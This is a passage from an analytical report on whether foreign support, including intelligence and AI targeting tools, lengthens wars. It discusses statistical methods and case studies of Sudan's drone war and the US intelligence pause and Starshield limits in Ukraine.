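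So American intelligence may have prolonged the war in 1982, by helping to save Iraq from defeat, and shortened it in 1988, by helping Iraq win. Neither claim is certain, because Iraq also had Soviet tanks, French aircraft, loans from the Gulf monarchies, nerve gas and missiles that could reach Tehran. Iran was exhausted, and in April 1988 it lost several vessels in a battle with the US Navy. Both episodes would appear as a one in Uppsala's intelligence column, so the column could not distinguish them. A regression on many such wars might well find an average effect near zero even if intelligence had a large effect in each of them.

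Human analysts interpreted the images in this case, so it is evidence about intelligence rather than AI. Software would mainly have changed the speed and amount of analysis. The case also concerns a war between states, and *External Intervention and Interstate War Duration* describes the effect of outsiders on the length of such wars as largely unexamined.

### Wars that never enter the data

The data on support are skewed because suppliers choose which wars to enter, and also because less violent conflicts are poorly covered. Uppsala records a conflict only in years when it kills at least 25 people in battle, and its records of support in quieter years are patchy. Rubin and Malone note in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War* that datasets on armed groups have included only those already engaged in significant civil war violence, so they can't be used to learn why some groups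 never reach that level.

The distortion can reverse a result. In a hypothetical set of 100 armed groups, 60 are weak and would fight for two years, and 40 are strong and would fight for ten. Without foreign help to the governments they oppose, all 100 wars take place and last 5.2 years on average. If foreign agencies share AI-processed intelligence with those governments, the governments break up the 60 weak groups before any war begins and defeat the strong ones in eight years instead of ten. The data then contain only 40 wars, lasting eight years on average. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the intelligence had lengthened wars by more than half, although it had prevented 60 wars and shortened the other 40.

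The choice of recipients could also make AI look more effective than it is. A company that wants its product to succeed will prefer an army with good communications and capable programmers, such as Ukraine's, and an army like that might have done well anyway. The public record is also selective. Journalists and investigators have examined Ukraine's drones closely, but the details of American help to Iraq took years to emerge, and some current intelligence sharing will probably take as long.

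### What would measure an effect of AI

The obvious plan is to extend the Uppsala data to the present, add a column for AI and repeat the Cox regressions. Better data would be welcome, but there are too few wars for this plan to work soon. A standard formula gives the number of war endings that a Cox regression needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent level of significance:

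endings needed ≈ 7.85 ÷ [s × (1 − s) × (ln h)²]

Here s is the share of wars with AI support, and h is the number by which that support multiplies a war's chance of ending at any given time. If a fifth of wars have AI support and it halves their chance of ending, researchers need about 100 endings to detect the effect. If it lowers the chance by a fifth, they need almost 1,000. Han and Keskin count fewer than 200 endings in Uppsala's whole record of civil war episodes from 1975 to 2017. Unless the effect of AI is very large, comparing whole wars will not detect it for decades.

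Researchers can learn more, and sooner, from changes within a war. Fearon and Laitin looked for wars in which foreign support had started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the fighting, and researchers can do the same with shorter interruptions. A supplier may cut off intelligence because of a political quarrel, as the United States did with Ukraine in March 2025, or a service may fail for technical reasons. If strikes behind the front fall off within days and recover when the service returns, the interruption probably caused the drop. Uppsala's event data are detailed enough for this in principle, since they record the village and day of each deadly event, and provisional data come out every month.

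When a supplier introduces a system in stages, researchers can compare the places that have it with the places still waiting. For example, brigades in the north might receive targeting software in March and brigades in the south in June. Between February and April, successful strikes on depots might rise from 10 to 18 a week in the north and from 10 to 13 in the south. If the south's rise of 3 is due to other causes, such as better weather or more ammunition, and those causes added 3 in the north too, the software accounts for the remaining 5 of the north's rise of 8. This assumes that strikes would have risen by the same amount in both regions without the software, which would be false if the supplier had started in the north because an offensive was about to begin there.

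Such comparisons need records of which unit had which software on which dates, how many targets the software proposed, how many the officers approved, and what happened afterwards. Outsiders rarely see these records. The companies and armies that hold them have good military reasons to keep them secret while the war lasts. They could release the records later, or give them to a few trusted researchers under conditions, but neither companies nor armies have an interest in publishing disappointing results.

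None of this would directly measure how long a war lasts. To link strikes to the end of a war, researchers would also have to record what each side demanded in talks and check whether the demands moved closer together or further apart after AI support began or stopped. Leaders exaggerate their demands in public, so changes in the private offers that mediators carry between the two sides would be much better evidence.

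## Sudan: both sides supplied with drones

Statistics on past wars suggest that aid to both sides makes a war last longer, and Sudan is the best current case for testing this. Both sides have received large numbers of foreign drones, and investigators have dated some deliveries closely enough to compare them with events at the front. The evidence concerns drones, air defences and foreign crews, and nobody has shown that AI chose the targets.

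The war began on 15 April 2023 between two forces that had seized power together in a 2021 coup. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan commands the army, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commands the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur, in western Sudan. More than 14 million people have fled their homes, according to *Foreign support drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

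### Who supplies which side

Egypt, Turkey, Iran and Russia reportedly back the army, and the evidence is strongest for Turkey. In March 2025 the *Washington Post* reported, based on leaked documents, that the Turkish company Baykar had sold the army six TB2 drones and 600 warheads for about $120 million. *How Sudan Became a Laboratory for Drone Warfare, Thanks to Abu Dhabi* (Zaidan, 2026) notes that by September 2025 the defence publisher Janes had verified three crashes in Sudan of the Akinci, a larger Baykar drone. Turkey has also offered to mediate. If the TB2 deal was an ordinary commercial sale, Uppsala's data would leave it out, although it may have mattered more than any gift the army received.

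The evidence that Iran supplied the army with drones consists of wreckage, cargo flights to Port Sudan, and statements by officials, who told reporters in 2024 that the army was flying Iranian Mohajer-6 drones. Ali Sadeq, then Sudan's acting foreign minister, denied that the country had obtained any weapons from Iran. Russia switched its support from the RSF to the army. Its Wagner mercenaries reportedly sent the RSF anti-aircraft missiles in 2023, but in 2024 Russia offered the army military aid while seeking a naval base on the Red Sea. Egypt, which has long been close to Sudan's officers, denied Hemedti's accusation in October 2024 that its aircraft had bombed the RSF. The *New York Times* reported in early 2026 that Akinci drones were flying missions over Sudan from an air base in Egypt's western desert.

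The RSF's main supplier is reportedly the United Arab Emirates (UAE), working through intermediaries. UN experts who monitor the arms embargo on Darfur wrote in January 2024 that there was credible evidence that weapons were being flown from the UAE to an airfield in eastern Chad and then trucked into Sudan. The UAE replied that the flights had carried humanitarian aid. In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American intelligence agencies had seen an increase that spring in Emirati shipments to the RSF, including Chinese-made drones.

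The most thorough public account so far came on 3 September 2026 from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan. *External Involvement Fuelling Sudan War* (2026), a UN News story on allAfrica, summarises the findings. The mission found that recruiters, transport firms and other private entities in countries including the UAE and Colombia had sent the RSF fighters, training and weapons through Chad, south-eastern Libya and the Somali port of Bosaso. It also found that up to 2,000 former Colombian soldiers had worked alongside RSF units, some operating combat drones. Its standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court would need.

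The mission found that people and entities based in or linked to the UAE had "played a significant role" in these networks, according to Africanews (2026). This is not a finding that the Emirati government ran them. The government called the allegations a "false media campaign", according to the Darfur Network for Human Rights in *Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's War Crimes* (2026). Chad denied knowing of any transfers, though the mission had found evidence of them in Chadian border areas. Colombia admitted that its citizens had taken part, and the mission found no evidence that the Colombian state was responsible.

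The mission has so far looked less closely at the army's suppliers. It has verified that foreign-supplied Akinci drones and Yiha III attack drones were used in strikes attributed to the army, including one on a market in Yabus, near the Ethiopian border. A Sudanese rights coalition has asked the UN to name the army's foreign backers, according to The National's *Sudan rights coalition urges UN to disclose SAF's foreign supporters* (2026). The National is an Abu Dhabi newspaper, so it has a reason to cover such requests, but the UN has in fact found less about the army's suppliers. Judging the two supply lines by the length of the UN's findings would probably underestimate the army's.

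### How the advantage moved

For most of the first two years of the war, the army had the only air force. It flew Russian-made jets and dropped bombs from transport planes, while the RSF had anti-aircraft missiles and small, short-range drones. Yet the RSF took most of Khartoum, nearly all of Darfur and, in December 2023, Wad Madani, the main city of the farming region south of the capital. Air superiority helped the army little while it lacked the infantry to hold streets, much as the sceptics would expect.

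The army then recovered. In March 2024 it retook the old centre of Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, with the help of Iranian drones and of civilian drones that, according to Zaidan, Ukrainians had helped it arm. It began a larger offensive that September and regained Wad Madani in January 2025 and Khartoum in March. The Turkish drones arrived during this period, but the army also gained a great many soldiers. Former Darfur rebels had joined its side in late 2023, the government had armed tens of thousands of volunteers, and in October 2024 an RSF commander in the Wad Madani area, Abu Aqla Keikal, defected with his men.

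The RSF answered with drones of much longer range. On 24 April 2025, about a month after Khartoum fell, researchers at Yale University reported six Chinese-made drones at Nyala, the RSF's main air base in Darfur. In early May, drones attacked Port Sudan, the army's wartime capital on the Red Sea, cutting off its electricity and stopping humanitarian flights. Zaidan writes that the Nyala drones had a range of 250 kilometres and could reach Port Sudan, but the two cities are about 1,500 kilometres apart. The drones that attacked Port Sudan either took off much closer to the coast or were of another type.

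Each side then responded to the other's equipment. The army's Akincis bombed RSF territory, and the RSF brought in what appears to be the FK-2000, a Chinese air-defence vehicle. The army replaced its anti-drone system with a newer Turkish one, the Hisar-A. In February 2026 an Akinci destroyed an FK-2000 in South Kordofan. Zaidan blames the UAE for prolonging the war, but the exchanges described in the article would need a supplier on each side.

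El Fasher, the last big city in Darfur that the army held, fell on 26 October 2025 after a siege of about eighteen months. The RSF used drones in the siege, but it also shelled the city, built an earth wall around it to keep food out, and used air defences that made flying too dangerous for the army to keep airdropping supplies to its garrison. Foreign air defences may therefore have contributed as much to the city's fall as foreign attack drones did.

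### The drone war of 2026

The mission says the war shifted to advanced aerial warfare in 2025, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war may amount to war crimes* (2026). By 2026 drones were killing more civilians than all other weapons combined. The UN Human Rights Office published its latest count on 17 November, in a press release that allAfrica carried as *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). The monthly averages below are calculated from its totals.

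| 2026 | Civilians killed | Killed by drones | Share | Drone deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | at least 1,390 | more than 1,110 | over 80 per cent | about 185 |
| July to October | 840 | close to 520 | about 62 per cent | about 130 |
| Ten months together | over 2,230 | over 1,630 | about 73 per cent | about 163 |

The office counted only the deaths it could confirm, so the true numbers are probably higher. Drone deaths per month were lower from July to October than in the first half of the year, perhaps because the rains slow the fighting, and then jumped in October. The Rio Times' *Sudan Peace Talks in Geneva End Without Deal* (2026), published on 28 October, gives a UN count of 306 drone deaths in three weeks.

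The targets also moved further from the front. Between 20 October and 4 November, 29 drone strikes that the UN attributes to the RSF hit power and fuel sites in 11 states. Millions of people lost electricity, including many who lived far from any fighting. These strikes are vertical escalation by the definition used here. The RSF could hardly have carried them out with the short-range drones it had in 2023.

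### Talks without the two armies

The Quad (the United States, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and the UAE) has led the diplomacy, though two of its members are accused of supplying opposite sides. In September 2025 it proposed a three-month truce, followed by a permanent ceasefire and a nine-month transition to civilian rule. The RSF accepted the truce that November, days after taking El Fasher, but kept fighting. The army rejected the truce. According to *Sudan's Army Won't Sign the Peace Plan Until the RSF Leaves Every City* (Diarra, 2026), the army had accepted most of an American plan by July 2026 but insisted that the RSF first leave every city it had seized since 2023.

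Burhan's position hardened in the autumn. Washington was pressing for a 90-day humanitarian truce and, according to sources cited by Reuters, had made Burhan's visa for the UN General Assembly depend on it (Sergey Eledinov, *Nobody Hands Over a Gun for Nothing*, African Arguments via allAfrica, 2026). On 6 October Burhan again ruled out negotiations and promised to fight until victory, while the army was trying to push into Darfur (*Sudan's Al-Burhan Rules Out Talks With Paramilitary RSF*, Daily Trust, Nigeria, 2026).

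The Geneva meeting that ended on 21 October without a ceasefire was never likely to produce one, so headlines about that outcome are a little misleading. Nearly two dozen countries attended, but neither the army nor the RSF did, because the meetings exist for mediators to coordinate with one another. *Peace Efforts Resume to End 'Drone War'* (2026), from UN News via allAfrica, lists the five earlier rounds, held in Cairo (twice), Djibouti, Nouakchott and Brussels since June 2024. Ncube (2026) points out in *Why Sudan Ceasefire Talks Failed Again in Geneva* that the mediators had to meet for a sixth time with no direct negotiation to support. That is a better indication of the state of diplomacy than the lack of a ceasefire.

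Little has changed since. In early November the UN's envoy, Pekka Haavisto, still hoped to meet the RSF's political allies, a bloc called Tasis, before Christmas (Ncube, 2026, *Sudan Peace Envoy Awaits Paramilitary Talks*). By the bloc's own account, it told five international organisations in Addis Ababa later that month to stay neutral, and they agreed to visit Nyala (Diarra, 2026, *Sudan Paramilitary Allies Demand Neutrality*).

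On 2 December, the UAE left the Quad. Its foreign ministry complained that the group had not fully agreed on Emirati priorities such as an immediate and unconditional ceasefire, and repeated that the UAE's role in Sudan was solely humanitarian, according to Reuters' *UAE withdraws from Quad grouping set up to end war in Sudan* (2026). An unconditional ceasefire would leave the RSF holding most of Darfur, while the army's terms would remove it from the region's cities. Sudan's government welcomed the departure and expected to engage "positively" with the other three members, according to the state news agency's *Sudan Welcomes UAE Announcement of Withdrawal From the Quad* (2026).

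Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was asked the same day whether this was a setback. He said that foreign partners needed to use their influence over the two sides and that Washington still wanted a truce of 60 to 90 days, according to the Bengali site 24 Live Newspaper's *United States Firm on a Humanitarian Truce in Sudan* (2026). If the UAE does have influence over the RSF, it can now choose whether to use it without answering to the group. Cunningham's argument about suppliers who can block a settlement applies whether or not they take part in the negotiations.

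### Would the war have ended sooner?

The war has lasted more than three and a half years, but its length is only weak evidence that outside supply has prolonged it. In the earlier illustration, a war has a one-in-five chance of ending each year without rival suppliers and a one-in-ten chance with them. After 3.6 years, about 45 per cent of wars without rival suppliers would still be going, against about 68 per cent of wars with them. So even if rival suppliers halve the yearly chance of an ending, they make a war as long as Sudan's only about one and a half times as likely.

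Han and Keskin's estimates give a rough forecast for Sudan. Four suppliers on the army's side and one on the RSF's make four opposed pairs. If none of the pairs are long-standing rivals, the war's chance of ending at any given time would be about 28 per cent lower than with no opposed pairs. If one pair are long-standing rivals, such as Iran and the UAE, which have disputed three islands in the Gulf since 1971, it would be about 46 per cent lower. But these figures apply averages from other wars to Sudan, and they assume that all five states are suppliers, which most of them deny or do not admit.

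The timing of the deliveries is better evidence, because it comes from the war itself.

| New supply | Next change at the front | Next response to talks |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian drones for the army, by early 2024 | Army retakes central Omdurman, March 2024 | Army stays away from American-led talks, August 2024 |
| Turkish drones for the army, during 2024 | Army retakes Khartoum, March 2025 | Burhan rules out negotiation |
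| Long-range drones for the RSF, by April 2025 | RSF hits Port Sudan in May and takes El Fasher in October | RSF accepts a truce, army refuses |
| Newer Turkish air defences for the army, by 2026 | Army tries to push into Darfur, October 2026 | Burhan rules out negotiation |

New equipment arrived before each change at the front, and the losing side's supplier responded within months. This looks much like the pattern Anderson describes, in which rival suppliers keep restoring the balance. But the order for the six drones at Nyala probably predates the fall of Khartoum, so the army's victory may have sped up the delivery without causing it. The list also includes only deliveries that outsiders noticed, and they notice more when the front is moving.

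Outside supply explains the army's refusal to negotiate much less well. The army refused when it was losing in 2024, when it was winning in early 2025, after it lost El Fasher, and again when it was advancing in October 2026. Burhan may always have expected more foreign help and so never had to think about defeat. Or perhaps no plausible change in the odds would have made the army accept the RSF as a partner.

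The quarrel that started the war supports the second reading. In December 2022 the generals had signed a plan for civilian rule that would merge the RSF into the army. The army wanted the merger to take about two years, and the RSF wanted about ten. Each feared what the other would do to it after a merger. This is an almost pure commitment problem, and it arose before either side received any of the drones described here. Events in El Fasher and the RSF's rival government in Nyala have since made a merger harder to imagine.

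Gold also pays for the war on both sides. The RSF controls mines in Darfur, and the army's government counted about 64 tonnes of production in 2024 in the areas it holds. For much of the war, most of the gold from both sides went to the UAE, which was therefore buying the army's gold while reportedly arming the RSF. Gold pays for foreign drones, so both sides would still have money to buy weapons if a supplier stopped giving them away.

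Neither commander could easily make peace without his allies' agreement. The army depends on the former Darfur rebels, Islamist brigades and Keikal's men. All of them want a reward, and some would have nowhere to live if the RSF kept Darfur. In 2025 the RSF allied with a rebel movement in the Nuba Mountains that has fought Khartoum on and off for decades. Sudan's earlier wars were also long, though they involved almost no armed drones. The second war between north and south lasted from 1983 to 2005, and the first Darfur war formally ended only in 2020.

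How the war would have gone without foreign drones depends on which side is assumed to lack them, and from when. If neither side had received any, the army would probably still have retaken Khartoum, perhaps a year later, because its extra soldiers mattered most in the street fighting. It would also have kept its monopoly of the air, so the RSF would have found it harder to starve El Fasher and could not have struck Port Sudan. Most likely, a weaker RSF would have been pushed back into Darfur and kept fighting there, and the war would have killed fewer people in the east.

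If only the army had received drones, the RSF might well have lost its hold on Kordofan in 2025, and this is the strongest case that outside supply prolonged the war. If only the RSF had received them, the army might have collapsed in 2024, though local militias would probably have kept fighting a force that had looted their towns. Sudan's government also blames the length of the war on backing for the RSF, and it objects to being treated as the RSF's equivalent, according to the Sudanese broadcaster Dabanga in *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo* (2026). The government leaves out the help that rescued its own army in 2024.

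Foreign supply therefore probably prolonged the large-scale war, by saving first the army and then the RSF from defeats that might have decided it. The drones' contribution is hard to separate from that of the air defences, ammunition and Colombian crews that came with them. It is much less likely that the two sides would have signed a settlement by now without the drones. Their effect on the violence is clearer than their effect on the war's length, because the RSF has no air force and could not have blacked out cities across 11 states without them.

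## Ukraine: AI and intelligence supplied, then briefly withheld

The use of AI in Ukraine is certain, unlike in Sudan, and much of the AI comes from abroad. In March 2025 the United States withheld part of its help to Ukraine for about a week, a rare chance to see what happens when a supplier stops. The pause mainly affected satellite images, coordinates and warnings, so it is better evidence about the effects of withholding intelligence than of withholding AI.

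### What came from abroad and what Ukraine built

The CIA began working closely with Ukraine's intelligence services after Russia's 2014 invasion. It has since trained their officers and built about a dozen secret bases near the Russian border, according to Military Times' *‘Everybody loves a winner’* (2026). After the full-scale invasion of 2022, American officers at a base in Germany passed the positions of Russian forces to the Ukrainians. Jones (2026) concludes in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College study, that American intelligence and the military became part of Ukraine's kill chain. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that officers in Germany had used Maven, an AI system, to find Russian equipment for the Ukrainians. AI had therefore processed some of the coordinates Kyiv received, but nobody outside the two governments knows how many.

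Ukraine has Palantir's software. According to The Insider, the company's Gotham product combines data and lets an officer direct sensors to find a target and then choose a weapon. Foreign companies also supply terminal guidance. Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet drones that Ukraine fires by the thousand. In 2025 the Pentagon paid another company, Auterion, to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits for small drones.

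Ukraine built the systems that connect these parts. Delta is a shared map of the battlefield that volunteer programmers started and the defence ministry took over. Soldiers and drone crews enter what they see, and other units can view it on a tablet or laptop almost at once. Avengers searches drone video for military vehicles and marks them for an operator. The defence ministry said in 2024 that Avengers was spotting about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. The number of different vehicles must have been lower, since one truck can appear in many videos.

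Even these systems use some foreign infrastructure. Some of Delta's servers are abroad, where Russian missiles can't reach them, and front-line units usually connect to Delta through Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX.

In return, Ukraine offers data. By the end of 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of video from drone crews. In January 2026 Fedorov, the newly appointed defence minister, announced that allies would be able to train their AI models on Ukrainian combat data. Companies can't easily get such footage elsewhere, because it shows real vehicles under trees, nets and smoke, filmed by cameras that the enemy is trying to jam. This gives Kyiv some leverage over its suppliers. The amount depends on the terms, because Ukraine can close access to data on its own servers but can't take back copies of the data or models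 that partners have already trained on it.

### One strike, step by step

Suppose Russian ammunition trucks are gathering at a warehouse 60 kilometres behind the front. An American satellite passes over, analysts notice more vehicles than the day before, and Kyiv receives the position. A Ukrainian unit sends a reconnaissance drone to check. Avengers marks the trucks in the video, an operator confirms them, and the target goes on the Delta map. Staff officers may use Palantir's software to compare it with intercepted calls and other reports. A commander then decides whether to attack and with which weapon.

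HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, can destroy the warehouse if the coordinates are exact. Attack drones are better for the trucks, which may drive off. A pilot flies the drone by satellite link, picks a truck on the screen and lets terminal guidance steer it for the last few hundred metres. Another drone films the result.

| Part of the strike | Foreign source | What Ukraine can use instead |
|---|---|---|
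| Finding the trucks | American satellite images and coordinates | Its own drones, intercepted radio traffic, European images |
| Recognising them | Maven, on the American side | Avengers |
| Combining reports | Palantir's software | Delta |
| Hitting the warehouse | HIMARS rockets | Ukrainian drones and missiles |
| Controlling and guiding the drone | SpaceX's satellite links, foreign guidance kits | Radio links, Ukrainian guidance modules |

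Ukraine has a substitute for every foreign part here, but the substitutes work less well farther from the front. Ukrainian drones see nearly everything near the front but very little deep inside Russia. Oleksii Teplukhin, who runs the Ukrainian AI company Griselda, explained in the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* (2025) that to destroy an oil depot, planners need to know where it is, what was there last week, and exactly where the distillation column stands.

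### Russia's suppliers

Russia has outside help too. Iran sold it Shahed attack drones and helped it make its own. North Korea sent artillery shells and ballistic missiles, and in October 2024 Russia deployed about 12,000 North Korean soldiers to its Kursk region, according to UNN's *ISW analyzed whether the activation of the Russian Federation in Kursk* (2025). Chinese companies sell many of the electronic parts in Russian drones. In January 2023 the United States sanctioned a Chinese satellite company, Spacety, for supplying radar images of Ukraine to the Wagner mercenaries.

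There is much less public evidence that foreigners supply Russia with AI. The V2U drone runs on American chips that no government meant Russia to have. But foreign shells, soldiers and drone parts also make it easier for Russia to fight on, so the argument that suppliers prolong the war applies to both sides. None of Russia's suppliers is known to have suddenly withheld support, as the United States briefly did with Ukraine in March 2025.

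### Six to eight days in March 2025

On 28 February 2025 President Donald Trump and Zelensky quarrelled on camera in the Oval Office, and within days Washington stopped sending Ukraine weapons and intelligence. Accounts differ on when the intelligence stopped. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) gives 3 March, and a Ukrainian officer in Kursk quoted by the Daily Herald received the last American coordinates for a long-range drone strike that day. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front daily, gives 5 March. Sharing resumed on 11 March, so the pause lasted six to eight days.

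Washington withheld only some of its support, and officials disagreed about which parts. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 8, 2025* (Harward, Evans and colleagues, 2025), written for ISW, collects the reports. An American mapping agency said it had suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought by the United States, but Ukraine could still use images it had bought itself. Two American officials told CNN that Washington was still sharing intelligence for defence and had scaled back what Ukraine could use to attack. But a Ukrainian government source told *Time* that Ukraine could no longer detect approaching Russian aircraft, which would have weakened its defence. The CIA also won an exemption and kept sharing intelligence on Russian threats, according to Awesome Capital's *NYT* (2026), a blog's summary of a *New York Times* report.

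The clearest effect was on strikes behind the front. A Ukrainian soldier said in Baltic Sentinel's *Trump's Intelligence Cut Gave A Significant Momentum For Russian Troops in Kursk* that HIMARS launchers had been firing constantly but had no targets once the intelligence stopped. ISW saw no reports of HIMARS strikes in support of the troops in Kursk on 7 or 8 March. One soldier's recollection and two days without reported strikes are limited evidence, but they are consistent, and HIMARS depends heavily on coordinates from outside. Kyiv Independent cites a Politico estimate that 80 per cent of Ukraine's intelligence came from abroad, most of it from the United States.

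The evidence on air defence is thinner. Russia fired two ballistic missiles on the night of 7 March, and Ukraine did not report shooting down either. Two missiles are too few to judge by, and even with full warning, Ukraine had too few Patriot batteries, its main defence against such missiles, to cover most of the country.

Delta and Palantir's software apparently kept working but received less data. Fusion software can only combine the data it receives, so a supplier of satellite images can weaken a recipient's AI by withholding those images.

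### How much of Kursk to blame on the pause

Ukraine seized part of Kursk in a surprise attack in August 2024 and held about 1,330 square kilometres at the peak. By 12 March 2025 Russian forces had retaken slightly more than 70 per cent of that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia’s Kursk* (2025). They retook about 285 square kilometres between the Oval Office quarrel and the talks that ended the pause, or about 26 a day, compared with an average of three or four a day over the previous six months.

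Much of the speed-up had other causes. One Ukrainian commander told Baltic Sentinel that Russian forces had already cut the supply lines when the intelligence stopped. They also outnumbered the Ukrainians. According to ISW, Russia had gathered enough troops for the job by the end of 2024 but had preferred to advance in eastern Ukraine, so a change in priorities probably explains some of the speed-up. On 8 March Russian soldiers tried to get behind the Ukrainian positions in Sudzha through an empty gas pipeline, an operation that must have taken more than a few days to prepare.

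ISW therefore wrote that a direct link between the pause and the collapse was not obvious. It also noted that Kremlin officials had said they meant to use the pause to do as much damage as possible. If Russia attacked harder because Ukraine had lost American intelligence, the pause contributed to the collapse even where the missing coordinates made no difference.

Weapons deliveries stopped as well, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of losing intelligence. But a Ukrainian official expected the army's artillery shells to last until May or June, so over a single week the loss of intelligence is much more likely to have caused trouble than the loss of deliveries.

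Ukrainian troops advanced near Toretsk and Pokrovsk, in the east, in the same period, so the pause didn't cause a general collapse. The comparison with Kursk is rough, because Ukrainian soldiers described the cut as one in intelligence on Russian territory, which may have affected troops in Kursk more than those in the east.

George Barros of ISW told the Washington Examiner that "correlation is not causation", but was "pretty confident" that the pause had hastened Ukraine's decision to withdraw. He added that Russia might have driven the Ukrainians out anyway. That seems about right. Ukraine probably left Kursk some days or weeks earlier because of the pause, and lost soldiers and equipment that a slower retreat might have saved. Events after the pause ended can't test this estimate, because renewed intelligence can restart strikes within days but cannot bring back lost ground.

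### A ceasefire that only one side accepted

On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for an immediate 30-day ceasefire. In the same statement, the United States promised to lift the pause immediately. Zelensky had suggested a truce in the air and at sea a week earlier, but that was the day after US weapons deliveries stopped, so it may also have been a response to pressure.

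The pause quickly put effective pressure on Ukraine, but it did not stop the war because Russia refused the proposed ceasefire. Yuri Ushakov, an aide to President Vladimir Putin, called it "nothing more than a temporary respite for the Ukrainian military". The bargaining model suggests that cutting off one side may fail because the loss of intelligence shifts the bargaining range towards Russia without widening it. A supplier that wants a ceasefire also needs leverage over the other side, and Washington did not use the pause to demand anything of Moscow.

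### What Washington could still switch off in 2026

Ukraine looked for substitutes. France, for instance, had already begun to supply AI. At the end of February 2025, before the pause, a subsidiary of the French arms company Safran signed an agreement to give Ukraine's military intelligence a data fusion platform for French satellite images. In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France now provided two-thirds of the intelligence Ukraine received from its partners (Farrell, 2026, *France replaces US as main intelligence provider to Kyiv, Macron says*).

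Yet in August 2026 Military Times still called American intelligence the one American asset Kyiv could not replace, especially for long-range strikes. Macron's figure may be correct and still be a poor measure of dependence. Warnings of ballistic missiles are a tiny share of the intelligence Ukraine receives, but they come from American satellites that detect the heat of a launch, and no European state has an equivalent network.

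Trump used Washington's remaining leverage that October to demand an end to Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian oil refineries, because he believed the strikes were causing a global diesel shortage. The United States threatened to end intelligence sharing if they continued, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing* (2026).

On the night of 13 October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. It returned the next day, but worked only at travel speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, traced the restriction to the White House, which called it a technical malfunction. A senior American official denied that Trump had ordered it, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua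 in *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

Around the same time, on 12 and 13 October, ballistic missiles hit Kyiv with no warning from Ukraine's partners, h.ua reported. Trump insisted that intelligence sharing had continued (Ruberry, 2026, *US is still sharing intel with Kyiv, Trump says*). Zelensky later told NBC that the United States had interrupted it and then "de-blocked" it (KSL, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*).

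The speed limit lasted longer. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that two soldiers said in mid-November that it was still in force and that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their former speed. Pilots use Starshield to steer interceptors into jet-powered Russian drones and to strike depots and command posts up to about 200 kilometres behind the front. The limit would make a better experiment than the 2025 pause because it started on a known night, has lasted weeks, and affects only drones that use Starshield. The Ukrainian army could therefore compare interception rates in units with and without the service.

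On 17 November Elbridge Colby, the American undersecretary of defence, asked Ukraine's backers to put front-line equipment first. He argued that deep strikes had not helped to end the war or slowed Russia's advances, and that attacks on civilian targets, such as warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, had probably hardened Russian resolve (Lorne Cook, 2026, *US urges Ukraine backers to prioritize front-line gear*). The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called the criticism senseless, and his British counterpart, Wes Streeting, said the strikes had weakened Russia's war machine, h.ua reported.

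Two days later Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes*, reported that Ukraine was pressing ahead with European support. Washington had taken about a week to move Kyiv in 2025, but in 2026 Kyiv planned to do more of what Washington had asked it to limit. The threats may still have had some effect, since Ukraine could triple its deep strikes and spare the refineries. Even so, American leverage over Ukraine's choice of targets has clearly weakened, because Ukraine makes its own long-range drones and European governments back their use. Washington still has a great deal of leverage through missile warnings and fast satellite links. Using it leaves Ukrainian cities less protected against Russian missiles and drones, a harm out of proportion to a dispute about diesel.

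### Did the support prolong the war?

Russia's foreign ministry says that European aid fuels escalation and delays negotiations. Many of Ukraine's supporters say that outside help stopped Russia from conquering the country. Both claims could be true. Without outside weapons and intelligence in 2022, Ukraine would have been much more likely to lose Kyiv, and the war between the two armies might have ended that year. Support would then have lengthened the war by preventing one side's victory, as drones may have done in Tigray. But Ukrainians who rejected a Russian government could have fought on as guerrillas, and irregular wars tend to last longer than conventional ones.

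AI had little to do with that early rescue. Russian troops had left the Kyiv region by April 2022, two months before Karp's visit, and AI guidance was not used on a large scale until 2025.

It is harder to show that foreign help later kept Ukraine from making peace. In March 2025 Ukraine accepted a ceasefire and Russia rejected it. Ukraine might have refused if its partners had not withheld intelligence, but CISAC's *Ukrainians* (2026) reports that visitors from Stanford found Ukrainians still unwilling, after an exhausting winter, to accept terms that amounted to surrender. Russia's demands seem to have mattered at least as much as foreign help.

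The dispute over deep strikes is about whether supporting them prolongs the war. In the bargaining model, burning refineries raises Russia's cost of fighting, which leaves more room for a deal. Colby's argument implies that attacks on civilian businesses also make Russians care more about winning, which leaves less room. Neither Colby nor the European ministers offered a measurement of either effect. Washington also wanted the refinery strikes to stop because it worried about diesel supplies and had signed a deal to import Russian diesel. Cunningham's work on suppliers with independent aims gives some reason to doubt that such a supplier judges the strikes only by whether they would help end the war.

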